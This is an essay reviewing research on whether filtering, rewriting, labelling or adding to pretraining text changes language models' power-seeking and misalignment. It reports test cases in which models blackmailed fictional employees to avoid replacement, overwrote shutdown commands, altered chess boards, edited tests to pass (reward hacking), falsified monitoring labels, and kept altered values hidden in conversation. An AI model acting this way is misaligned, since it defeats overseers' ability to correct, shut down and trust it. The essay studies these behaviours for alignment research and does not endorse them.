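Suppose an operator tells an assistant to keep a website running for a year, and the assistant then reads an email from the operator saying that a new assistant will replace it on Friday. Any assistant that can plan can work out that it won't be able to restart the site after that. A filter would have to remove practically everything about planning to prevent this inference. Assistants also read new documents as they work, and O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could use biology information filtered from the training data when a prompt supplied it.

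However, knowing that power is useful is different from being disposed to seek it. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) distinguishes the claim that power would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of goals from the claim that a wide range of agents will pursue it. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. Likewise, the assistant in the example can know that its replacement will interrupt the task and still leave the decision to the operator.

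Tice and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence that a filter can change a model's disposition separately from its knowledge. Their questions spelled out the misaligned action, so the filtered model didn't have to think of scheming by itself, and it rejected the action more often than the unfiltered model did. But these models were small and weren't trained to reason at length. A model that reasons for several pages before acting has more opportunities to persuade itself to interfere.

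### Rewards for results

Frontier developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever it did on the successful attempts. Software can often check the result, for example by running a program's tests. If holding on to extra access or evading a time limit leads to more successes, the model will do it more often, even if it has never read about anyone doing so.

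*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a skeptical review of research on AI scheming, describes two experiments that researchers have taken as signs of power-seeking. In one, AI agents playing chess against a strong program occasionally altered the board in their favor, especially when told they couldn't win by normal play. In the other, models working through a series of math problems sometimes overwrote a command to shut them down, even when they were instructed not to. Neither experiment used models pretrained on filtered text, so the results don't show how much of the behavior came from rewards during training and how much from the pretraining text.

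The theoretical argument that a model could seek power without reading about it comes from instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an agent reasons to survive and gather resources. Several researchers have tried to prove versions of this idea, and one well-known theorem is by Alexander Turner, who later warned about self-fulfilling misalignment, and colleagues (2021). Suppose an agent reaches a fork where the left path leads to shutdown and the right path leads to a choice of three other outcomes. If its favorite outcome is equally likely to be any of the four, the agent goes right three times out of four. This result depends only on which outcomes each path leaves open, not on what the agent has read.

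An earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015) divides the universe into regions and gives a superintelligent agent preferences about what happens in each. The agent prefers to drain resources from regions it is indifferent to if it can get more value from those resources elsewhere.

Thorstad raises five objections to using such theorems as evidence that AI will disempower humanity:

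- Many of them prove something weaker. Turner's theorem concerns keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and it doesn't establish how far an agent would go. Most people want money, few rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world.
- They describe agents clever enough to defeat humanity, but model them with simple forms of reinforcement learning that psychologists consider inadequate for human thought.
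- They assume almost nothing about the designers. In the example of the fork, drawing the favorite outcome at random tells us what happens if nobody chooses the agent's goals with any care.
- Some of the dangers they identify have simple technical fixes.
- Their agents lack moral understanding or motivation, although existing AI systems can already reproduce many human moral judgments.

These are good objections to treating the theorems as proof of a coming catastrophe, but they are less reassuring about a filter, which can fail well before any catastrophe. A model that learned through rewards to resist shutdown, or to keep passwords it no longer needed, would already have the disposition the filter was supposed to prevent. The objection about designers does show that developers can address this by choosing training tasks where handing back control earns as much reward as keeping it.

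The objection about morality is awkward for advocates of filtering, because filtering could weaken the moral understanding that Thorstad's argument relies on. A model presumably learns many of its moral judgments from text in which people behave badly and others criticize them. A filter that removed the bad behavior would often remove the criticism too.

Measurements during training don't show a steady rise in power-seeking. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested the open model OLMo 3 for behavior such as self-preservation, acquiring resources, deception and resisting oversight at several points during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The rate of such behavior rose from 25.0 percent at the start to 46.1 percent around step 200, then fell to 11.8 percent by the end. In preliminary results for a version with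 32 billion parameters, the rate fell from 35.5 to 22.4 percent, but those results compare only the start and the end, so they would miss a temporary rise.

Reinforcement learning can therefore nearly double the rate of such behavior and later reduce it to less than half its original rate, without changing the pretraining text. These changes are at least as large as the differences that Tice and colleagues found between their filtered and unfiltered models, although the tests aren't comparable. They didn't use this kind of training, so nobody knows whether their filter's advantage would remain after it. For a frontier developer, this is probably the most important gap in the evidence.

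### Fine-tuning on bad advice

Fine-tuning, or further training on a small, specialized dataset, can also change a model's behavior far outside the subject of the data. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) recounts how Betley and colleagues discovered this by training a model to answer harmless requests with code containing hidden security flaws. The model then expressed racist and sexist views and suggested self-harm in reply to questions unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

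Tice and colleagues tested whether different pretraining text could prevent it. Besides their filtered and unfiltered models, they had trained two on unfiltered text with about 1 percent machine-written documents added. These documents described misaligned AIs for one model and well-behaved AIs for the other. They fine-tuned each of the four models separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports. In each dataset, a user asks an innocent question and the assistant gives a subtly harmful answer.

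The researchers then asked the models open questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. The researchers counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish.

All four models became broadly misaligned after training on each of the three datasets, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. After training on the medical advice, the filtered model answered a question about gender roles with the claim that men should hold most decision-making power. After training on the financial advice, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs recommended absolute censorship to a would-be world ruler. Fine-tuning also made the models choose the misaligned action much more often on the researchers' two-choice questions.

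This is the clearest evidence that a filter can improve a model's starting point without making the improvement last. But the filter removed only depictions of AI. It left human tyrants and bigots in the corpus, and the two answers above sound more like them than like rogue machines. The features that Vetter and colleagues linked to such behavior respond to villains in general, so a filter for all power-seeking agents might leave less of that behavior for bad advice to bring out. Nobody has tested this.

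Whether filtering would prevent emergent misalignment depends on why it happens. If fine-tuning brings back a villainous character learned in pretraining, removing villains should help. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured the distance between each test question and the center of the fine-tuning data in the model's internal representations before fine-tuning. Questions closer to the center drew more evil answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They also report that the effect is fundamentally different from a change of persona. If they are right, a corpus without villains may offer little protection, although changing the corpus could also change which questions the model represents as similar.

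Safety training doesn't seem to make much difference either. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI's researchers repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on incorrect answers made it about as misaligned as it made the ordinary version.

A company that keeps its model private can check its own fine-tuning data, but removing harmful actions from that data may not be enough. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), researchers prompted a model to behave badly in agent tasks, removed the harmful actions from the resulting records, and fine-tuned other models on what was left. The misalignment still carried over. The researchers suspect the tendency is spread through details such as which tools the original model used and in what order.

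*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports a similar failure when a student model learns from a teacher's guidance on the student's own answers. Before each update, the researchers discarded answers that a judge rated as misaligned or incoherent, keeping 80 to 85 percent. The final rate of misaligned answers hardly changed: 39.6 percent with filtering and 39.3 percent without for a Llama model, and 33.8 percent with filtering and 34.4 percent without for an OLMo model. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) adds that fine-tuning can cause misalignment even when the examples are well aligned in their original context.

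If anyone can download a model's weights, the developer can't check the data others use to fine-tune it. O'Brien, who worked on both the AI-only filter and the biology filter, reports modestly positive results from a different approach, meant to make good personas withstand later training, but doesn't consider it ready for production.

### The cost of ignorance

Clarke's concern that a filtered model may be bad at spotting deception applies to power-seeking too. Suppose Linda shows an assistant a job reference David wrote for her and asks whether it will help. A model that has read many stories about rivals may point out that the praise is oddly faint and ask whether David wants the job himself, while one that has read hardly any may tell her the letter is balanced.

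The best experimental evidence for this worry concerns toxic language. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models, with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive content. The posts made up as much as 25 percent of the corpus. Models trained on more 4chan posts produced more toxic text, up to a 4chan share of 20 percent, but they were also better at recognizing it.

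The researchers then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. The table shows how toxic their output was on one test, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Method | No 4chan | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example conversations | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse replies | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
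| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means finding the internal directions that represent toxicity and pushing the model's activity away from them as it writes. Strong steering noticeably damaged both models' ability to predict ordinary text. But weak steering made the 4chan model less toxic than strong steering made the clean one, with much less damage. The advantage was largest when about 10 percent of the training data came from 4chan, and shrank at higher percentages.

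Li, Chen and colleagues explain this with a measure they call entanglement. If each concept corresponds to a direction in the model, written as a vector v of length 1, then:

entanglement of concept i = the largest value of |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j

An overlap of 0 means a concept is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 means it lies along the same line as another concept. In a tiny model with 12 concepts and only four dimensions, some overlap was unavoidable. Concepts with few training examples overlapped most, and the overlap fell as the researchers added examples. Pushing a model away from a concept that overlaps heavily with others also pushes it away from those others.

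If the same is true of power-seeking, a model trained on few examples of scheming might represent it in nearly the same way as ordinary planning. A developer who later suppressed the scheming would then damage the planning too, even though the filter was meant to spare planning and strategy. This is an extrapolation from abusive forum posts, which are easy to recognize by their wording. The clean corpus was also almost free of toxic text, whereas a power-seeking filter would leave explanations of fraud and coups in place.

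Tice and colleagues found one similar result with text about AI. Adding documents about misaligned AIs throughout pretraining raised the misalignment rate on the article questions from 45 to 51 percent. After post-training, however, this model had a lower rate than the unfiltered one, whichever role the researchers gave it. They suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behavior easier to target in post-training, as in the toxicity experiments. But other ways of adding such documents left the finished models more misaligned.

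A model may also need to have read about bad conduct to judge its own. Suppose a model in reinforcement learning discovers that it can pass a programming test by editing the test. If it has read about this problem, known as reward hacking, it can recognize it as a common flaw in training setups. A filtered model may be less likely to try the trick, but if it does and is rewarded, it has less context for interpreting what happened. It might draw a broader lesson, for example that deceiving its supervisors is acceptable, and be less likely to correct itself.

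Ignorance would also make a model less useful for safety research, which was Raemon's concern, and for officials who ask chatbots about the risks of advanced AI. An AI-only filter that removes explanations along with stories would leave a model badly informed for both purposes. A power-seeking filter that keeps explanations would do less harm, but explanations are a poor substitute for stories. A textbook chapter on fraud, for example, teaches less about how swindlers justify themselves than stories that follow their reasoning.

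### The case for a weaker prior

The best reply to all these objections is that a filter can help even if the model regains the knowledge. A model's prior here is how likely it is to behave in a certain way before post-training begins. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) argues that post-training may be unable to correct a bad prior. At the start of post-training, a model could settle on playing an assistant that is sincerely aligned or one that only pretends to be. Both would give the same replies during training, so rewarding those replies can't favor the sincere one.

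Bayes' rule makes the argument more precise, if we treat training as a way of updating on evidence:

odds after training = odds before training × (probability of the replies if sincere ÷ probability of the replies if pretending)

Training doesn't change the odds between sincerity and pretense when both are equally likely to produce the trained behavior. If pretraining makes sincerity four times as likely as pretense, the chance of pretense stays at 20 percent however long the training continues. A filter that raised the odds of sincerity to 19 to 1 would cut that chance to 5 percent. An essay explaining how an AI could deceive its trainers wouldn't necessarily undo the improvement, because a model can learn that deception is possible without getting any evidence that it is itself a deceiver.

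Real training only loosely resembles this calculation, and the numbers are invented. Reinforcement learning can also favor the pretender if deception earns more reward. But Tice and colleagues make the related point that a model that starts post-training close to the intended values may be less likely to pick up a bad goal early on and then hide it to protect it from further training.

They also found that differences created in pretraining persisted through further training on harmless material, and they cite Ji and colleagues (2025), who found that models tended to drift back toward behavior learned in pretraining. A weaker prior may therefore survive ordinary updates, even though it didn't survive fine-tuning on bad advice.

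Some versions of Claude blackmailed fictional company employees in up to 96 percent of test scenarios that threatened the model's goals or existence, according to *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail people from "evil" AI stories online* (Thubron, 2026). No Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in testing, and Anthropic credits additional training rather than a corpus filter. But *Better Bedtime Stories for AI* (Finn, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that, in situations earlier post-training hadn't covered, Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and reverted to "prior expectations from pre-training data". A filter would be most useful in situations like these, which developers didn't foresee and in which the model has to fall back on what it read.

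## Keeping the text and changing how it is presented

A developer can also change what a model falls back on without removing anything. This is most attractive for documents that a filter can't classify safely, such as the Bismarck biography. Another is a heist novel, which meets the written definition of a target document because the crew gains control of money it has no right to by deceiving people entitled to stop it. But the novel also contains hundreds of pages of characters planning, anticipating opponents and improvising when something goes wrong, which a developer trying to preserve planning and strategy would want to keep.

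The developer could leave both books in the corpus and add others in which agents behave well. It could also rewrite the worrying passages, attach a warning to them, or record every text as a statement by a particular person.

### Adding agents who behave well

Upsampling means adding documents of a chosen kind so that they make up more of the training text. Tice and colleagues had language models write the 1 percent of text about well-behaved AIs that they added to one model's unfiltered corpus. For each of the test questions based on articles, the language models wrote about 2,800 documents, including news reports, textbook chapters and film synopses. In many of these, the AI considers the misaligned action and explains why it won't take it.

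Before post-training, the misalignment rate on the article questions fell from 45 to 9 percent, compared with 31 percent for the AI-only filter alone. The model might have learned the answers from the new documents, which described the same situations as the questions. The rate also fell from 40 to 6 percent on the textbook questions, for which the researchers had written no documents. Both sets are about AI safety, so this shows that the effect extends to similar questions. OpenAI's experiment with added stories, described earlier, found no consistent benefit in realistic chats or agent tasks.

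Tice and colleagues also added the same documents to the filtered corpus. The table shows misalignment rates on the article questions, in percent. After post-training, the researchers told the models that they were AI assistants:

| When the documents were added | Before post-training, unfiltered | Before post-training, filtered | After post-training, unfiltered | After post-training, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
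| Never | 44.7 | 30.9 | 41.0 | 31.4 |
| Throughout pretraining | 9.2 | 4.2 | 12.4 | 10.6 |
| Only in midtraining | 6.0 | 2.3 | 20.2 | 17.5 |
| Only in an extra 1 billion tokens at the end | 0.9 | 2.8 | 14.4 | 14.5 |

Once the good examples were in the corpus, filtering usually helped by only a few points before post-training, and the gap largely disappeared afterward. When the researchers gave the finished models no role, the filtered model with documents added throughout did slightly worse than the unfiltered one (15.6 percent versus 13.2 percent). Tice and colleagues concluded that the small gains don't justify the complexity of filtering and the risk of losing useful text.

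Adding the documents also lowered the average score on the seven standard tests, from 0.49 to 0.45 when they were added throughout training and to 0.47 when they were added only near the end. Filtering alone had lowered it to 0.48. The largest drops were on elementary science, from 0.85 to 0.74, and on common sense about physical objects, from 0.66 to 0.55. Tice and colleagues suggest that the original web corpus had been tuned for several of these tests, so almost any addition would lower the scores. Some of the drop could also be due to chance.

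The kind of document seems to matter a great deal. Tice and colleagues also tried long fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and loyal AI companion. These stories reduced misalignment much less than documents written for the test situations. This may be because most of a novel is about scenery, plot and other characters, or because those documents resembled the test.

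All the added text was about AIs, so its effect on power-seeking learned from human characters is unknown. Similar text about people might include George Washington resigning his command in 1783, or an invented regent who hands over the throne on the day the heir comes of age. Adding such text would leave the Bismarck biography and the heist novel intact, but it would probably have less effect, for two reasons. First, good behavior by AIs was rare in the documents that Tice and colleagues labeled by hand, so 1 percent of new text could greatly change the balance, but ordinary text already contains plenty of honest treasurers and generals who obey orders, so adding more might change little. Second, the number of real examples like Washington's is limited. If a developer invented more and presented them as history, the model would overestimate how often rulers give up power, so the invented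 ones should be recognizable as fiction.

### Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail

Anthropic used a similar remedy after Claude blackmailed fictional engineers in tests. Kutasov and colleagues now mostly attribute the blackmail to a gap in safety training that left Claude to fall back on its pretraining. Nearly all the safety examples used to train Claude 4 were ordinary chats, whereas in the blackmail tests the model worked on its own and could send emails. They also considered whether safety training had accidentally rewarded such behavior or whether other training had generalized badly.

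A related test supports this. Claude Sonnet 4 had the chance to sabotage cancer research, and it misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Safety training had apparently taught the model to behave well as a character called Claude, and under another name it relied more on what it had learned from text about AIs in general. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes Anthropic as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

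The remedy left that text in place. Kutasov and colleagues gave pretrained models further training on two kinds of machine-written documents. Some discussed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it wants the model to think and behave. Others were stories about AIs that live up to it. Training on a large set of both lowered an experimental model's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In a smaller version of the experiment, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at making the model harmless.

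Many of the stories, none of which were about blackmail, described ordinary difficult conversations, and the narration showed how the character set boundaries, dealt with self-criticism or stayed calm. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents reduced misbehavior by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether these psychological details matter or whether any stories about kind AIs would have the same effect.

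Experiments with chat examples suggest that a character's reasons matter. Training on examples in which the assistant only declined to do wrong lowered the average rate of misbehavior on three tests from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant also discussed its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A small set of conversations in which Claude advised users about their own ethical dilemmas worked as well as a set of test-like scenarios 28 times its size.

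The most helpful stories are full of characters who have goals and reason about what to do, so a consistent agency filter would remove those stories along with the ones about villains.

The remedy's success also doesn't prove that science fiction caused the blackmail. Good examples could help whatever the cause, and nobody has pretrained a Claude model without the suspect stories to test whether it still resorts to blackmail. Models also still misbehave. In July 2026, Anthropic published four case studies in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, helped with fraud, falsified labels for AI monitoring and coached whistleblowers.

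### How easily later training overrides the added text

Text added before post-training can influence what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about their intended values, then gave both the same fine-tuning, and the models ended up with different values. But this effect may not last if the later examples favor another motive.

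*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models that choose which of five ships to send on a trading run. A model could either pick the cheapest ship or follow a charter of seven rules. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the cheapest ship was also the right choice under the charter. When cost and the charter later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time.

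The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones that favored profit over the charter, and repeated the fine-tuning. The model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only chatted with it would have missed the change.

The added documents were also a weak substitute for direct examples. When fine-tuning demonstrated only five of the seven rules, documents about the whole charter raised compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 percent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 percent in the smaller Gemma 3 27B. The gains shrank when the documents described those two rules without showing anyone following them.

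These results are compatible with Anthropic's, because Kutasov and colleagues followed their documents with training that rewarded similar conduct, while Baines and colleagues introduced a competing motive. For power-seeking, even a small share of reinforcement learning tasks that reward a model for keeping access might outweigh many stories about agents who give it up. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their documents would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. The experiments with bad advice suggest that the effects of a filter might be just as fragile.

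### Rewriting the worrying parts

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tested rewriting on a large scale, as a way to make models refuse harmful requests. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, using a different treatment for each level of harm:

1. Two classifiers scored each document from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), and the higher score counted.
2. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, rewrote documents that scored from 1 to 3 as podcasts, textbook chapters, conversations between a parent and child, and other educational formats.
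3. Documents that scored 4 or 5 became conversations in which someone makes a harmful request and an assistant refuses and explains why. The researchers then turned these conversations into articles on the same moral lessons.
4. In a further version, the researchers inserted a warning tag at random points in unsafe text, amounting to 5 percent of its length.

All the models received the same kind of safety training afterward, followed by a little harmless training on math problems, which often weakens safety training. The researchers then counted how often harmful requests succeeded:

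| Pretraining text | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Raw text | 38.8% |
| Only documents that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten documents added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons added | 20.0% |
| Warning tags added | 8.4% |

Keeping only the safest documents made the model worse than using the raw text. Maini and colleagues think the model had seen too little harmful material to learn how to respond to it, which fits the results of the 4chan experiments. Adding rewritten documents made the model better than using the raw text. The later gains are less surprising, since a model that has read many refusals has been trained on almost exactly what the test measures. None of the tests concerned scheming or power-seeking.

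Maini and colleagues say that rewriting preserves historical facts, but their own example casts doubt on this. The original, a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, includes the place and year, mentions three Black victims and adds that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about a picture from "a long time ago" that showed people hanging from trees. The published opening of this version omits the year, the city, the number of victims and the souvenir trade. It also adds the trees, which aren't in the original and don't match the event, since the mob in Duluth used a light pole.

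The parent's explanation that lynching came from racism is true and useful, but a model trained only on such conversations would learn that lynching was wrong and learn very little about what happened in Duluth. The standard tests could hardly have detected this loss, since all the models scored between 27 and 29 percent on MMLU, where guessing would score 25 percent.

The same scoring rules would count against a political history, because a brief mention of political beliefs can give a document 2 points and a detailed reference to illegal activities can give it 4. The Bismarck biography would therefore probably be rewritten for middle-school students, as the instructions specify. A detailed account of a coup could become a conversation in which someone asks for help overthrowing a government and an assistant politely declines.

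Clarke's version of rewriting changes the conduct, whereas Maini and colleagues' instructions keep the central ideas and change the presentation, which is safer if the facts survive. A developer could write better rules that require the rewriting model to preserve every name, date, action and consequence, then have a second model list the facts in both versions and reject any rewrite that loses or adds one. The instruction that each sentence must be safe when read alone would still be a problem, because the story of a betrayal depends on sentences that look innocent until the reader learns what someone was hiding.

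Changing how the heist novel is told risks damaging its plot rather than its factual accuracy. If the narrator explains each deception as it happens and says why it is wrong, the reader no longer has to work out what the guards believe or what the crew is planning. The novel would still be about a robbery, but a model trained on it would get less practice at inferring intentions.

It may be better to keep the original wording and add comments, as Minder and colleagues did in their experiment with first-person comments. A note after the story of Linda and David could say that David should have told Linda he wanted the job and asked someone else to write the reference. This keeps the events and the concealment in the text and adds a judgment the model can learn from.

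### Attaching a warning

Warning tags also leave the original words in place. The model learns to associate the tag with unsafe text, and developers can use this association to filter what it writes. At each step, Maini and colleagues' software considers several possible continuations, discards the half most likely to be followed by the tag, and chooses among the rest. When the researchers introduced the tags only during later fine-tuning, about 30 percent of harmful requests succeeded, compared with about 8 percent when the tags were present from pretraining.

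Attaching warnings to depictions of power-seeking, instead of removing them, would make false positives much less harmful during training. If a classifier mistook a lawful succession for a usurpation, the model would still be trained on the passage. But false positives would still do some harm when people used the model. If most political history had a warning attached, software that steered the model away from text with warnings would also steer it away from political history, and a student who asked how Bismarck provoked France might get a vague answer. A developer could turn the steering off when the model is explaining something and on when it is choosing actions, but the software would need to tell the two apart reliably. Nobody seems to have tested such warnings on depictions of power-seeking.

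### Recording who said what

Another approach marks every text, so no classifier has to decide which ones are dangerous. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes converting all sources into two kinds of record. A factual observation reports a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. A communication act reports that someone said something, along with the source, venue and time. Most ordinary text would become communication acts, including remarks that can't be true or false, such as "Hello!", which would become a record that a particular person said hello.

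Suppose a newspaper prints a conversation in which a chatbot writes, "I don't want to be switched off." Here is roughly what would happen to that sentence:

1. The conversion produces a record that, according to a certain newspaper on a certain date, the chatbot wrote those words. This can be true whatever the chatbot wanted.
2. A part of the system called the Explainer proposes statements that might account for the record. One must be the claim itself, that the chatbot didn't want to be switched off. Others might be that it was imitating science fiction, or that the user had asked it to play a part.
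3. The Predictor, the model being trained, estimates how likely each explanation is, given all the other records.
4. Someone asks whether the chatbot would resist being switched off. The Predictor answers with a probability.

An ordinary language model might pick up the chatbot's apparent goal, but in this design the goal is something for the Predictor to explain.

This suits history well because historians treat their sources similarly. Bismarck wrote in his memoirs that he had shortened the telegram without adding or altering anything. The conversion would record that he made this claim, and the Predictor could weigh it against both versions of the telegram and his reasons for wanting to look clever. The heist novel would become a record of what its author wrote, and the Predictor could still learn from the crew's plan how robbers think.

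The safety argument concerns harms that would require many coordinated errors, such as repeatedly underestimating the danger of the steps in a plan. Its main result is an upper limit:

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Before training, some of the possible Predictors would be dangerous. R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group with similar scores on the training objective, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. With invented values of one in a billion for R and 1,000 for C, the chance would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, but the theorem doesn't establish their size. The argument also depends on several assumptions:

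- The Predictor learns only from converted records, and nobody has selected the data or the starting assumptions to steer it toward a harmful result.
- Training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. This rules out reinforcement learning based on those effects.
- Dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of performance, and training doesn't happen to favor them.
- A guardrail withholds answers when the predicted risk of harm is too high, and a Predictor that perfectly matched the evidence would be safe behind it.

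The argument doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of agents that developers build around the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues also specify what the conversion must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm for it. This is a large gap because web pages often don't identify their author or date, and some text contains several layers of claims, such as a report of a rumor about a speech.

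Developers of ordinary language models could use the same labels, but these would probably help less on their own. A model trained on a passage labeled "Bismarck wrote" still has to predict Bismarck's next words, so it learns to write as him. The label might help it keep his voice separate from the assistant's, but the safety argument also relies on the new training method. Bengio and colleagues don't plan to start from an existing language model, although they suggest fine-tuning one on converted records could provide useful evidence.

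### Choosing a treatment

The experiments on text about AI suggest that adding good examples works better than removing bad ones. No comparable experiment has tested text about human power-seeking, so the choices below are based on what each treatment would preserve. "Mark" means adding a source label or a warning, and "balance" means keeping the document and adding others in which agents behave well.

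| Document | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails and scam scripts | Remove | They are acts of fraud, and the corpus can keep explanations of how fraud works. |
| Posts urging AIs to deceive their operators | Remove | They address the model directly, and little other knowledge depends on them. |
| A career guide that recommends blackmailing rivals | Rewrite | The exact wording doesn't matter, and a new version can explain how to recognize blackmail. |
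| A biography of Bismarck | Mark | Rewriting could lose or invent facts, and removal would leave German unification unexplained. |
| A dictator's memoirs | Mark | The claims are self-serving, but they are evidence of how the dictator justified seizing power. |
| Research on deceptive AIs | Mark | A model needs it to help with safety research, and a label can present it as findings about particular systems. |
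| A novel about an AI that escapes | Balance | Added examples of well-behaved AIs worked much better than filtering in the closest experiment. |
| A heist novel | Balance | The planning is worth keeping, and other stories can show skilled planners who turn down the job. |
| The story of Linda and David | Leave alone | Office rivalry is common, and it teaches a model to notice what people conceal. |
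| Economics textbooks and chess commentary | Leave alone | They explain strategy without depicting anyone who exceeds their authority. |
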